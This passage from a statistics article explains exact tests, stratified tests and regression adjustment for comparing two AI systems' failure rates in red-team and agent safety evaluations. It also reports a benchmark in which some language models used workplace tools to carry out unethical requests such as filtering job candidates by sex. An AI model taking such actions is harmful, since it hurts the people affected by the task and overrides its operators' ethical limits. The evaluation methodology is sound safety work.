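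The argument applies to AI evaluations only if evaluators randomly assigned attacks to systems. If red-teamers chose which system to attack, the simple tests are no better justified than the regression.

### Fisher's exact test

In the running example, 19 of 60 attacks succeeded, 6 on A and 13 on B. Suppose each attack would have had the same outcome on either system. Then the same 19 attacks would have succeeded under any assignment, and chance decided only how many of them went to A. The probability that A received k of them is

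P(k) = C(30, k) · C(30, 19 − k) / C(60, 19)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without replacement. The binomial model with a common failure rate θ leads to the same formula, because the probability of every result with 19 failures in total contains the same factor θ¹⁹(1 − θ)⁴¹, which cancels. Fisher's exact test therefore does not require an estimate of θ.

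Adding P(k) for k from 0 to 6 gives 0.047, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.095. The two large-sample tests gave p-values of 0.045 and 0.052 for the same totals.

Much of the gap comes from discreteness. With 19 failures in all, the next more uneven split is 5 against 14, with a p-value of 0.025. No split has a p-value between 0.025 and 0.095, so a test at the 5 per cent level produces false positives only 2.5 per cent of the time. A common remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and is 0.060 here. Using it means the false positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below 5 per cent. However, *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) cites calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and failure rate, in which the rate stayed within that limit in 90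 to 95 per cent of cases.

### Unconditional tests

Fisher's test considers only results with the same total number of failures as the one observed. If the evaluators ran the attacks again, the total would probably differ. Unconditional tests consider every possible pair of results, which brings back the unknown θ. They deal with it by taking the worst case:

p = maximum over θ of the total probability of all results at least as extreme as the observed one

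Because the p-value is calculated at the least favourable θ, it is valid whatever the true θ is. Schnuerch and colleagues describe a version by Suissa and Shuster that ranks results by the difference between the two failure rates. In the running example, two systems that both failed at the pooled rate of 32 per cent would differ by seven or more failures 7.0 per cent of the time. This probability is highest when θ is 50 per cent, and the p-value is that maximum, 0.092.

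This is hardly better than Fisher's 0.095, because the raw gap is a crude ranking. It treats 0 failures against 7 as no more extreme than 6 against 13, although the first result is much harder to explain by chance. Fay and Hunsberger recommend breaking such ties by ranking the less variable results as more extreme, which lowers the p-value to about 0.06. *Unconditional Exact Tests in the exact2x2 R package* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2024) gives the formulas for this and several other rankings.

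Boschloo's test ranks the results by their Fisher p-values and also gives a p-value of about 0.06. It can never give a larger p-value than Fisher's test, because the chance of a Fisher p-value of 0.095 or less is at most 0.095 for any θ, and Boschloo's p-value is the maximum of that chance over all values of θ. Barnard's test, the oldest of the group, builds its ranking by starting with the most extreme result and repeatedly adding the neighbouring result that raises the p-value least. It had the highest average power in a comparison that Fay and Hunsberger review, but it is slow to compute.

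Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to fix the total. Frank Yates defended Fisher's approach, arguing that the total carries almost no information about the difference between the groups. He thought the extra power of unconditional tests matters only to people who insist on a fixed threshold, and that they should report the p-value instead. Most of those who discussed his paper agreed, including Barnard, who had proposed the unconditional approach. More recent reviews favour unconditional tests because of their power. Their advice seems better when a release decision depends on a fixed threshold.

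Because the data are discrete, adding an observation can raise an exact test's p-value whether the observation is a success or a failure. In Fay and Hunsberger's example, one group has 5 successes in 9 and the other has 7 in 7, and an unconditional test gives a p-value of 0.0496. One more observation in the second group raises it to 0.051 if it is a success and to 0.172 if it is a failure. An evaluator who tries several exact tests or sample sizes can therefore often find a p-value below 0.05.

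### Exact McNemar test for paired prompts

McNemar's test is for paired prompts and uses only the discordant ones, on which the systems disagree. Suppose that, of 40 prompts, both systems fail on 5 and neither fails on 21. On 3 prompts only A fails, and on 11 only B does. If the systems are equally safe, each of the 14 discordant prompts is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 3 or fewer going against A is

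(1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 0.029

and doubling it gives p = 0.057. At least six discordant prompts are needed to reach significance at all, since five out of five in one direction gives 0.063.

The mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.035 for the same data, and the large-sample version, which divides the difference of 8 by √14, gives 0.033. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed the false positive rates of all three versions exactly in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate never exceeded 3.7 per cent for the exact test or 5 per cent for the mid-p test, but reached 5.4 per cent for the large-sample test. They advise against the exact test and against the large-sample test with a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts being whole numbers.

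Software for AI evaluations does not always follow this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that uses the exact test below 25 discordant prompts and the continuity-corrected test above that. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p in small samples. Mid-p seems a sensible default for a few dozen prompts. Evaluators should choose the version of the test before seeing the results, because when discordant prompts split 3 to 11, the choice determines whether the difference is significant.

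### Two failure rates

A similar argument works for counts of failures per hour or per request. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004) trace the test to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940, and propose an unconditional alternative. Suppose A runs for t_A hours and B for t_B, and both produce Poisson failures at the same rate. Given the total number of failures, each one comes from B with probability

t_B / (t_A + t_B)

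so B's count follows a binomial distribution and the unknown rate drops out. With equal exposure the probability is one half, the case that *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) sets out. If A commits 3 violations and B commits 10, the chance of 3 or fewer out of 13 is 378/8,192, or 0.046, and the two-sided p-value is 0.092. A rate more than three times as high is therefore not significant when it rests on 13 violations.

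Unequal exposure makes the distribution lopsided, so the two-sided p-value depends on how the analyst defines it. In the earlier example of 6 failures in 400 hours against 9 in 250, each failure has a 38 per cent chance of coming from B. The chance of 9 or more failures coming from B is 0.075. Doubling it gives 0.15, while adding up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one gives 0.11.

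The choice of two-sided p-value can determine whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000. The standard function in the statistical language R gives a p-value of 0.042, while doubling the smaller one-sided p-value gives 0.061. Fay and Hunsberger prefer doubling because a safety conclusion almost always has a direction, and half of a doubled p-value is a valid one-sided p-value.

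### The Mantel-Haenszel test

None of the tests applied to the running example so far allows for B having received more of the multi-turn attacks. The Mantel-Haenszel test does, by applying Fisher's reasoning within each attack type and adding up the results. In a stratum with n attempts, a on system A and b on system B, and m failures altogether, equally safe systems would give B an average of

E = m · b / n

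failures, with variance

V = m · (n − m) · a · b / [ n² · (n − 1) ]

| Attack type | Failures on both systems | Expected on B | Observed on B | Observed − expected | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role play | 6 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| Multi-turn | 13 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Total | 19 | 10.8 | 13 | 2.2 | 2.25 |

The strata are independent, so their variances add. The test statistic is 2.2² / 2.25, or 2.15, and comparing it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.14. A continuity correction, which subtracts half a failure from the 2.2, raises p to 0.26.

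An exact version combines the two hypergeometric distributions. It lists every way the 6 role-play failures and 13 multi-turn failures could be divided between the two systems by shuffling the system labels within each attack type. Under this shuffling, B would have 13 or more failures in total 12.6 per cent of the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25, or 0.16 with mid-p.

The direct requests do not affect the test. None of them succeeded, so B's number of failures on them is zero however the evaluators assign them. The expected count and the variance are therefore both zero, and a thousand more direct requests without a failure would leave the p-value at 0.14. Prompts on which two systems agree drop out of McNemar's test for the same reason. Fagerland and colleagues point out that if each prompt forms its own stratum of two attempts, the Mantel-Haenszel statistic reduces to the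 square of McNemar's, with each discordant prompt having an expected count of ½ and a variance of ¼. The test therefore tolerates very small strata, which made logistic regression with one coefficient per prompt fail.

### The stratified risk difference

The size of the difference comes from the same ingredients. In each stratum, the observed minus the expected count equals the difference in failure rates multiplied by a·b/n, the stratum's units of information. Dividing the total of 2.2 by the total information gives the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference:

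(4.8 × 0 + 5 × 0.20 + 4.8 × 0.25) / (4.8 + 5 + 4.8) = 2.2 / 14.6 = 0.15

This matches the marginal difference of 15 points estimated earlier, because the three weights are nearly equal. The direct requests do count here, because their 4.8 units are in the denominator, and without them the difference would be 22 points. Including them is reasonable, since two systems that both refuse every direct request are equally safe on that part of the mix.

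In *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator*, Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024) found that an early formula by Greenland and Robins underestimates the standard error when strata are small, because it estimates each variance as p̂(1 − p̂)/n. Qiu and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead. In the running example, this raises the standard error from 9.9 to 10.4 points and gives a 95 per cent interval from about −5 to 36 points.

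The tests give quite different p-values for the same 60 attacks.

| Test | Adjusts for attack type | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wald, separate variances | no | 0.045 |
| Pooled z | no | 0.052 |
| Fisher, mid-p | no | 0.060 |
| Suissa-Shuster, ranked by raw gap | no | 0.092 |
| Fisher, exact | no | 0.095 |
| Mantel-Haenszel, no continuity correction | yes | 0.14 |
| Exact stratified, mid-p | yes | 0.16 |
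| Exact stratified | yes | 0.25 |

Adjusting for attack type made the comparison more precise, reducing the standard error from 11.6 points to 10.4. But the p-value rose because the estimated difference fell from 23 points to 15.

### Lost power

Critics rightly object that basic exact tests give up too much power. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs each test would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25-point difference, averaged over 15 scenarios. The exact McNemar test needed 49, the mid-p test 43 and the large-sample test 42. When episodes are expensive, the exact test's guaranteed control of the false positive rate may not justify six extra pairs, since the mid-p test also controlled that rate in every scenario.

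Better exact tests also exist. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) notes that unconditional tests tend to be the most powerful tests that guarantee their error rate. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) presents exact tests with nearly the same power as non-exact ones. It recommends one of them for trials of up to 300 participants, for which the test takes at most about two hours to compute.

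An exact test that ignores a strong covariate loses power for a different reason, and a better ranking of results cannot recover that power. The Mantel-Haenszel test largely avoids this loss when the covariate is categorical. In simulations by Schnuerch and colleagues, it had about as much power as the versions of standardisation that controlled the false positive rate.

### Continuous and numerous covariates

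Stratified tests need categories, so an evaluator who wants to adjust for prompt length or a difficulty score must divide it into bands, which discards information. Adjusting for several covariates soon produces too many strata. For example, three attack types, two languages and five difficulty bands make 30 strata, which leaves two attempts per stratum in an evaluation of 60 attempts. If the evaluators assign attacks to systems without regard to strata, both attempts in a stratum go to the same system 49 per cent of the time, and that stratum then contributes nothing to the comparison. On average, only 7.6 of a possible 15 units of information remain.

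Evaluators can prevent much of this loss if they sort the attacks by predicted difficulty, pair neighbours and toss a coin to decide which attack in each pair goes to which system. Every pair then contributes, all 15 units remain, and McNemar's test applies. The evaluators must know the covariate before they assign the attacks, which is realistic for a fixed set of prompts but not for attacks that red-teamers invent as they go.

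When it is too late to change the design, moderately coarse strata are the best option. Qiu and colleagues advise against overly fine strata because estimating the variance requires at least two attempts per system in each stratum. In their reanalysis of a cancer trial with 156 patients in 21 hospitals, adjusting for hospital raised the difference between treatments from 1.8 points to nearly 6. The Greenland-Robins standard error was too small for strata of that size. Regression still has an advantage over stratified tests because it can use a continuous covariate directly.

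### A null of no difference in any stratum

The null hypothesis of the Mantel-Haenszel test is that the systems are equally safe on every attack type. Evaluators often want to test the weaker hypothesis that the systems are equally safe on average. Qiu and colleagues show that the test does not control its false positive rate for this weaker hypothesis.

Suppose two attack types are equally common and system B receives three quarters of the attempts of each type. System A fails half the time on both types, while B fails 90 per cent of the time on one and 10 per cent on the other, so the average difference is zero. The test understates the variance, using a value proportional to 0.16 instead of 0.21, and in a large sample it declares a difference about 9 per cent of the time. If each system received half the attempts, the test would overstate the variance and declare a difference about 3 per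 cent of the time.

Rejecting the hypothesis that these systems are equally safe on every attack type is arguably correct, because they do differ and a safety team would want to know it. But it would be a mistake to report the result as evidence that B is worse overall. For a claim about the average, Qiu and colleagues recommend basing both the test and the interval on the risk difference with their standard error. That method is designed for large samples, however, and Schnuerch and colleagues found that it produced too many false positives in their smallest trials. With a few dozen attempts, the Mantel-Haenszel test and a table of the differences by attack type are safer.

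### Violations that come in bursts

The test for two rates assumes Poisson counts, so overdispersion can inflate its false positive rate too. Suppose both agents always retry a forbidden command once, so that violations come in twos. Comparing 2 violations with 10 gives a p-value of 0.039, but comparing the independent incidents, one against five, gives 0.22. The test is called exact because it calculates the p-value without approximation, but the result can still be misleading if the assumed distribution is wrong.

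Evaluators can avoid the problem by scoring each episode once, according to whether it contained any violation, and comparing the systems with Fisher's or the Mantel-Haenszel test. Repeated commands within an episode then don't affect the error rate. This scoring discards the number of violations, so evaluators who care about the counts need a test that keeps each episode's count intact and treats the episode, rather than the violation, as the independent unit.

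## Regression adjustment with corrected standard errors

Regression can adjust for covariates that would leave a stratified test with too many small strata. Splitting 60 attempts into 30 strata by attack type, language and difficulty band loses about half the information in the comparison. A regression that treats difficulty as a number needs only four coefficients for the same covariates. Estimating them would raise the variance by about 8 per cent, according to the formula of Siegfried and colleagues.

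Regression can also give an estimate, an interval and a test for the same quantity, whereas the Mantel-Haenszel test and risk difference address different ones. The test's null hypothesis is that two systems are equally safe on every attack type, while the risk difference estimates an average over types.

The gain in precision varies. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites simulated trials of COVID-19 treatments in which adjustment reduced the required sample size by 4 to 18 per cent. Hammerschmied, Stock and Schnuerch (2026), in *Quantifying and Calibrating Precision Gain From Covariate Adjustment in Clinical Trials*, derive the largest gain possible in a big sample. If two systems receive equal numbers of attempts and have overall failure rates P_A and P_B, adjustment can remove at most this share of the variance of the difference:

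Var[ p_A(x) + p_B(x) ] / ( 2 · [ P_A(1 − P_A) + P_B(1 − P_B) ] )

In the running example, the two failure rates add up to 0, 60 and 125 points for the three attack types, and the formula gives 31 per cent. The gain is large because the same attacks tend to succeed against both systems. Hammerschmied and colleagues construct a case where the covariate moves the two risks in opposite directions. It raises the risk from 56 to 97 per cent in one group and lowers it from 44 to 3 per cent in the other, so the sum stays at 100 points. Adjusting for it did not improve the precision of the risk difference, although it cut the variance of the risk ratio by 10 per cent. An attack tuned to one system could have the same effect in a safety evaluation.

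### Standardisation step by step

Standardisation, also called g-computation, turns a logistic regression into a difference in failure rates. Liu and Xi (2023), in *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials*, set it out in four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression of failure on the system and the covariates.
2. For every attempt, predict the probability of failure on A and on B, whichever system actually received it.
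3. Average the predictions for each system over all attempts.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

With S = 1 for system B and S = 0 for system A, the model is

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β_S · S + β_X · x

and the standardised difference is

δ̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ p̂ᵢ(B) − p̂ᵢ(A) ], summed over all n attempts

Here p̂ᵢ(A) and p̂ᵢ(B) are the two predictions for attempt i. In the running example they depend only on the attack type.

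| Attack type | Predicted on A | Predicted on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 0% | 0% |
| Role play | 19.4% | 40.6% |
| Multi-turn | 50.7% | 74.5% |
| Average over the 60 attacks | 23.4% | 38.4% |

The difference is 15.0 points, the same as the stratified estimate. The predictions differ slightly from the observed rates because the model assumes that switching from A to B multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for every attack type.

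That assumption may be wrong, but a randomised evaluation doesn't depend on it. Logistic regression sets its coefficients so that, for each system, the predicted failure probabilities over the attempts it received add up to its observed failures, here 6 and 13. Errors in the model therefore average out in a large sample, which is why standardisation gave the right answer in Freedman's simulations when the regression coefficient did not. If red-teamers chose which system to attack, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

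### Adjusted odds ratios

The regression directly estimates the difference between systems as β_S, a conditional log odds ratio. In the running example β_S is 1.04, so B's estimated odds of failure are 2.84 times A's within each attack type, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 11.

The raw totals, 13 failures in 30 against 6 in 30, give an odds ratio of 3.06. The comparable adjusted ratio is 2.04, calculated from the standardised failure rates of 38.4 and 23.4 per cent. The figure of 2.84 is a different quantity, so comparing it with 3.06 would wrongly suggest that the uneven split of attack types hardly mattered.

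The conditional ratio is larger because the attack types differ so much in difficulty. Multiplying the odds by 2.84 adds 24 percentage points to a failure rate near 50 per cent but nothing to a rate of zero. Averaging the failure rates before computing the odds gives a smaller ratio, as in the balanced trial that Morris and colleagues constructed. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Because of it, adding another predictive covariate tends to move the conditional odds ratio further from 1, so two evaluations that adjust for different covariates may report different ratios for the same pair of systems. The standardised difference doesn't have this problem and seems the better headline figure.

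### Estimating the standard error

Statisticians agree on how to calculate the standardised difference but not on its standard error. Ge and colleagues published an early formula in 2011:

Var(δ̂) = gᵀ V g

V is the covariance matrix of the fitted coefficients, and g contains the rate at which δ̂ changes with each coefficient. The formula treats the mix of attacks as fixed, so it leaves out the extra uncertainty if the 60 attacks are a sample from a wider population.

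Ye, Bannick and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Variance Estimation for Covariate-Adjusted Unconditional Treatment Effect in Randomized Clinical Trials*, pointed out this missing component, and also that V is wrong if the logistic model is wrong. Their replacement needs only sample variances and covariances of the outcomes and predictions. For system t, which received a share π_t of the attempts, the variance of the standardised failure rate is v_t / n, where

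v_t = (variance of the residuals on t) / π_t + 2 · (covariance of outcomes and predictions on t) − (variance of the predictions for t over all attempts)

The last term in the variance of the difference is a similar one for the covariance between the two systems. According to *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes*, this criticism helped persuade the US Food and Drug Administration to drop the 2011 formula from its final guidance on covariate adjustment.

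Liu and Xi keep the structure of the older formula and repair both faults:

Var(δ̂) = gᵀ V_HC3 g + (sample variance of p̂ᵢ(B) − p̂ᵢ(A)) / n

The last term accounts for the changing mix. V_HC3 is a robust covariance matrix that divides each squared residual by (1 − h)², where h is the attempt's leverage. This more than offsets the average shrinkage of the residuals.

Ignoring the changing mix of attack types should cause few false positives, because the missing variance term is zero when two systems are equally safe on every type. Schnuerch and colleagues nevertheless attribute false positives partly to this omission. It has more effect on the width of an interval around a real difference that varies by type. In the running example, where the predicted differences are 0, 21 and 24 points, the term adds 2 per cent to the variance.

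The bootstrap estimates the standard error without a formula. The analyst draws 60 attempts at random, with replacement, from the 60 observed, refits the regression, recalculates δ̂, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of these estimates is the standard error. This method accounts for changes in the mix of attempts between samples and for uncertainty in the fitted model, but different random seeds give slightly different answers. Some resamples also have too few failures to fit the regression, and discarding them distorts the result.

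Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Robust Score Test in G-computation for Covariate Adjustment* that the main robust estimators approach the same value in large randomised samples, even if the regression model is wrong. The estimators can differ in small samples, and *The RobinCar Family* (2026), which describes software for these methods, warns that the differences may appear when outcomes are rare.

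### Leaving one attempt out

Most of these formulas still use residuals that are too small because the model was fitted to the same data. One remedy is to multiply the estimated variance by (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), where n is the sample size and p is the number of covariates. Alene and colleagues note that this factor has no formal justification outside linear regression, and the correction can be too small. In their simulation with 50 patients and 10 covariates, it would raise the average reported standard error only from 76 to 86 per cent of the true standard error.

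*Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* removes the overlap between fitting and prediction. It starts from the influence function, which measures how much each attempt pulls the estimate up or down. When half the attempts go to each system, the influence of attempt i is

φᵢ = ± 2 · [ yᵢ − p̂ᵢ ] + p̂ᵢ(B) − p̂ᵢ(A) − δ̂

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p̂ᵢ is the prediction for the system that received the attempt, and the sign is plus for B and minus for A. The older plug-in method uses predictions from the full model. The new one refits the model n times, each time without attempt i, and uses that fit to predict attempt i:

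Var(δ̂) = (1/n²) · Σ φ₋ᵢ²

The full model gave one of the two role plays that succeeded against A a 19.4 per cent chance of success, so its residual is 0.81. When the model is refitted without that attempt, it predicts 13.8 per cent and the residual grows to 0.86. The first residual was smaller because the full model had been partly fitted to the outcome it was predicting. This overfitting is worst when the events being predicted are rare. One of the paper's simulated trials had 250 patients but only about six events from which to estimate eight coefficients.

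All the methods in the table below use the same estimate of 15.0 points.

| Variance estimator | Mix of attacks | Standard error (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function, full model | random | 9.7 | 0.12 |
| Ge and colleagues | fixed | 9.8 | 0.13 |
| Ye and colleagues | random | 9.8 | 0.13 |
| Influence function, leave-one-out | random | 10.2 | 0.14 |
| Liu and Xi, HC3 | random | 10.8 | 0.16 |

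The choice makes little difference with two covariate coefficients and 19 failures, but it can matter a great deal with more coefficients or fewer failures. In the paper's simulated trial of 50 patients with six covariates, leaving one out reduced the false positive rate from 18 to 7 per cent.

None of these standard errors includes any uncertainty about the direct requests, because the predictions and outcomes for those requests are all zero, and so are the residuals. But with no failures in 20 attempts, the Wilson interval for the true failure rate extends up to 16 per cent.

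### Score tests and t tables

A better variance estimate still leaves the choice of null distribution. Zhang and colleagues propose a score test, which modifies the Wald statistic by adding a term to the denominator:

Q = δ̂² / [ Var(δ̂) + δ̂²/n ]

They compare Q with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The extra term makes Q smaller than the squared Wald statistic, so the test rejects less often. Zhang and colleagues describe the term as a penalty that grows when the model fits badly. But rearranging the inequality shows that the test simply requires the Wald ratio to exceed a higher threshold:

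1.96 / √(1 − 3.84/n)

This threshold is 2.03 for 60 attempts and 2.10 for 30. It is the same for one covariate as for ten, so the score test alone cannot correct for overfitting that shrinks the variance estimate.

Michael Fay and Barry Graubard proposed another approach in 2001. They correct the robust variance for its bias and then read the p-value from a t table, or equivalently an F table for the squared ratio. The degrees of freedom depend on how noisy the variance estimate is. A rough version of their calculation, which ignores the correlation between residuals, is

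d = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the amount that attempt i is expected to contribute to the variance. If every attempt contributed equally, d would be n. In the running example it is about 34, because the direct requests contribute nothing and the eight multi-turn attacks on A contribute more than their share. The threshold is then 2.03, the same as for the score test. The two approaches differ more when a handful of attempts dominate the variance, for example when one system received very few. The t table responds to that and the score test does not.

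### Firth's penalty

The direct requests cause separation in the running example, and software typically stops at a coefficient of around −20 for them, with a standard error in the thousands. The systems can still be compared, because the odds ratio and the standardised difference approach limits of 2.84 and 15.0 points as that coefficient falls. Schnuerch and colleagues found that separation could affect 30 per cent or more of their simulated datasets with 30 or 60 patients and strong covariates. Standardisation performed about as well as usual when a covariate caused the separation, but most methods performed worse when the treatment itself caused it, and removing covariates did not help.

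Some analysts nevertheless remove covariates. Liu and Xi dropped them one at a time whenever the software failed to converge. In the running example, dropping attack type would give the unadjusted difference of 23 points. Removing the direct requests instead would give about 22 points, as it did for the stratified estimate. Neither is a good solution to the problem, which arose because one attack type never succeeded.

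David Firth's 1993 penalty keeps every coefficient finite. It acts like adding a small fraction of a failure and an equal fraction of a non-failure to each attempt, in proportion to that attempt's leverage. For k failures in n attempts with no covariates, it changes the estimated failure rate from k/n to (k + ½)/(n + 1), so 0 in 20 becomes 2.4 per cent. In the running example, the penalised model gives direct requests a failure probability of 1.5 per cent on A and 3.9 per cent on B, and the odds ratio shrinks from 2.84 to 2.60.

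The extra outcomes pull every prediction towards 50 per cent. The penalised model predicts 19.6 failures in the 60 attempts instead of the observed 19, and the relative error is larger when failures are rarer. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) describes a correction called FLIC that shifts only the intercept until the predicted total matches the observed total, so the odds ratio does not change. The paper rates a second correction, FLAC, slightly higher. FLAC predicts more accurately but adds some bias to the estimated effects.

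Standardisation is robust because its predictions match each system's total separately. The intercept correction matches only the overall total, which is not quite enough for comparing two systems. After this correction, the model predicts 6.1 failures for A and 12.9 for B, when the observed numbers were 6 and 13. Alene and colleagues restore the separate matches by refitting a small logistic regression that shifts A's and B's predictions by different amounts. The standardised difference is 14.7 points with the intercept correction and 15.6 with their method. Their method is preferable when attacks were randomly assigned, since it doesn't rely on the penalised model being right.

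Firth's penalty reduces bias in the coefficients, but overfitting still shrinks the residuals, so the analyst must also apply one of the corrections above.

### Three models missing from a regression

Separation also occurs in very large evaluations. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 language models would use workplace tools to carry out unethical requests, such as filtering job candidates by sex. Each model faced 6,480 cases, which combined 108 scenarios, six versions of each scenario, five languages and two system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). One version had no social pressure, and the other five each added a different kind. Only one of the system prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests.

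Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, took no harmful action in any case. The logistic regression gave each model its own coefficient, which for these three would have been minus infinity, so it was fitted only to the other 27 models. In this regression, removing the ethical instructions multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5.

Dropping the three models did not change that odds ratio. A model that never fails is equally compatible with any effect of the prompt on the odds, so the regression would have approached the same estimate with all 30. But dropping them would change the difference in failure rates. Across all 30 models, harmful actions rose from 2.8 per cent of cases with the ethical instructions to 13.6 per cent without them, a difference of 10.9 points. Across the remaining 27, the difference would be about 12.1 points, which overstates the effect on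 the whole panel by a ninth because the excluded models had a difference of zero.

The loss is more serious for a comparison between models. The regression has no estimate for the three models with the best records, yet it keeps others that are hardly distinguishable from them. GPT-5-mini, for example, stayed in with a failure rate of 0.05 per cent, or about 3 cases in 6,480. An exact test of three failures against none gives a p-value of 0.25.

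Bonás and colleagues avoid most of this by basing their claims about language on paired tests that include all 30 models, and by publishing every model's failure rate. With only two systems, dropping the one with no failures would make a comparison impossible. An evaluator who wants to use regression to compare the models themselves could keep all of them by using Firth's penalty.

### Counts and exposure

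Poisson regression adjusts counts of failures for covariates and for unequal exposure:

log(expected failures) = log(exposure) + β₀ + β_S · S + β_X · x

The log of the exposure is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the hours doubles the expected failures. The exponential of β_S is the rate ratio. Unlike an odds ratio, it does not change just because the analyst adds a balanced covariate. If B's rate is 2.4 times A's on every attack type and both systems have the same mix of exposure, B's overall rate is also 2.4 times A's.

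For the earlier example of 6 failures in 400 hours against 9 in 250, the log rate ratio is 0.88 with a standard error of 0.53, and the p-value is 0.10. If the variance of the counts is twice what a Poisson distribution allows, the correct standard error is 0.75 and the p-value is 0.24. Robust standard errors can reflect this extra variation if the analyst enters each episode as a separate observation, but not if the analyst enters only the two totals, which contain no information about how much episodes vary.

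Negative binomial regression models the extra variation by setting the variance of a count with mean μ to μ + kμ². The dispersion parameter k has to be estimated from the same small sample. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2020), in *Accurate inference in negative binomial regression*, warn that the usual estimate of k can be badly biased in small and moderate samples, which distorts the tests of the other coefficients. For the agent in the earlier example, whose episodes average 3 forbidden actions with a variance of 7, k is 0.44. If k were estimated at half that value, the assumed variance would be 5 and the false positive rate about 10 per cent. Kenne Pagui and colleagues adjust the equations that define the estimates, extending the idea behind Firth's penalty. Their version also converges in many cases where the standard fit fails.

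Corrected variances do not account for skewness, which unequal exposure can cause even when the Poisson model is right. A saddlepoint test replaces the normal approximation with one that uses the whole shape of the null distribution, including its skew. In the earlier example of four failures, where A ran three times as long as B, the chance that B has three or more of them is 5.1 per cent. The normal approximation gives 1.0 per cent and the saddlepoint approximation gives 5.4 per cent. The saddlepoint calculation also works with fitted means from a regression, where no simple exact test exists. But it relies on those means and the assumed distribution being correct, so overdispersion or too many coefficients can still produce false positives.

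### Regressing scaled counts

*An Empirical Method for Analyzing Count Data* (Sun, Amoafo and Qu, 2026) assumes no distribution for the counts. It divides each patient's count by the average exposure in that patient's group, so that the scaled counts average to the group's overall event rate. Suppose system A ran for 400 hours in 40 episodes, an average of 10 hours each, and failed 6 times. An episode with two failures gets a value of 0.2 and one with none gets 0. The 40 values average 0.015, which is A's failure rate per hour.

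An ordinary linear regression of these values on the system and the covariates then gives an adjusted rate for each system. The analyst divides the difference between the log rates by its robust standard error to get a z-statistic for the rate ratio. Sun and colleagues advise against dividing each count by its own exposure. With that method, one failure in a six-minute episode would count as ten failures per hour and could dominate the average.

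In 5,000 simulated trials per scenario, the new method and a negative binomial regression with an offset and robust standard errors both had false positive rates close to 5 per cent in most scenarios. Both rejected the null hypothesis slightly too often when the variance was eight times the mean. Adjusting for a patient's earlier event count increased the power of the new method whenever that count was correlated with the outcome count. The same adjustment sometimes reduced the power of the negative binomial regression, probably because the adjusted model no longer matched the data.

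The smallest simulated trial had 400 patients, so the results provide little evidence about evaluations with a few dozen episodes. The method uses the same robust standard errors that are too small in small samples, and it cannot produce an estimate when one system has no failures, because the log of zero is undefined. It also treats exposure as fixed in advance, but an agent episode may end early because the agent did something forbidden, in which case the failure shortens the exposure. Evaluators can prevent this by setting each episode's length beforehand or by counting failures per episode instead of per hour.

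## Null distributions built from the evaluation's own data

Even after correcting the standard error, analysts usually take the p-value from a normal or t distribution, and with only a few dozen attempts the statistic may not follow either one. Evaluators can instead build a null distribution by creating many datasets in which the systems do not differ and running the planned analysis on each. The p-value is the share of these datasets that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. This works for almost any statistic, including adjusted ones whose null distribution has no known formula.

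"Data-adaptive null distribution" is a loose name for methods that build the null distribution from the evaluation's own data. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates for case–control study* (Choi, Labadorf and colleagues, 2017) uses a "data adaptive method" that re-estimates the distribution of a test statistic from permuted data. In simulations of overdispersed gene counts for 10 patients and 10 controls, negative binomial regression had a false positive rate of 10 per cent with one irrelevant covariate and 15 per cent with five. Using the re-estimated distribution brought both rates under control. The phrase does not seem to have caught on for adjusted counts and rates, as papers from 2025 and 2026 tend to name the particular method instead.

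| Method | Source of the null data | Main assumption | Control of false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | Shuffled system labels | Every shuffle was as likely as the real assignment | Exact at any sample size |
| Permuted adjusted score | Shuffled labels, with a covariate-adjusted statistic | As above, or a correct model of the average outcome | Exact in the first case, approximate in the second |
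| Parametric bootstrap | Outcomes simulated from a model with no system effect | The model is right about averages and spread | Approximate |
| Empirical null | The middle of a large set of test results | Most of the comparisons are null | Approximate, needs many comparisons |
| Self-comparison | One system run against itself | The self-comparison is as noisy as the real one | Approximate |

### Shuffling the system labels

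A permutation test keeps every outcome and covariate fixed and reassigns only the labels "A" and "B". Freedman recommended this test for randomised experiments, and the proof that it is valid takes only a few lines.

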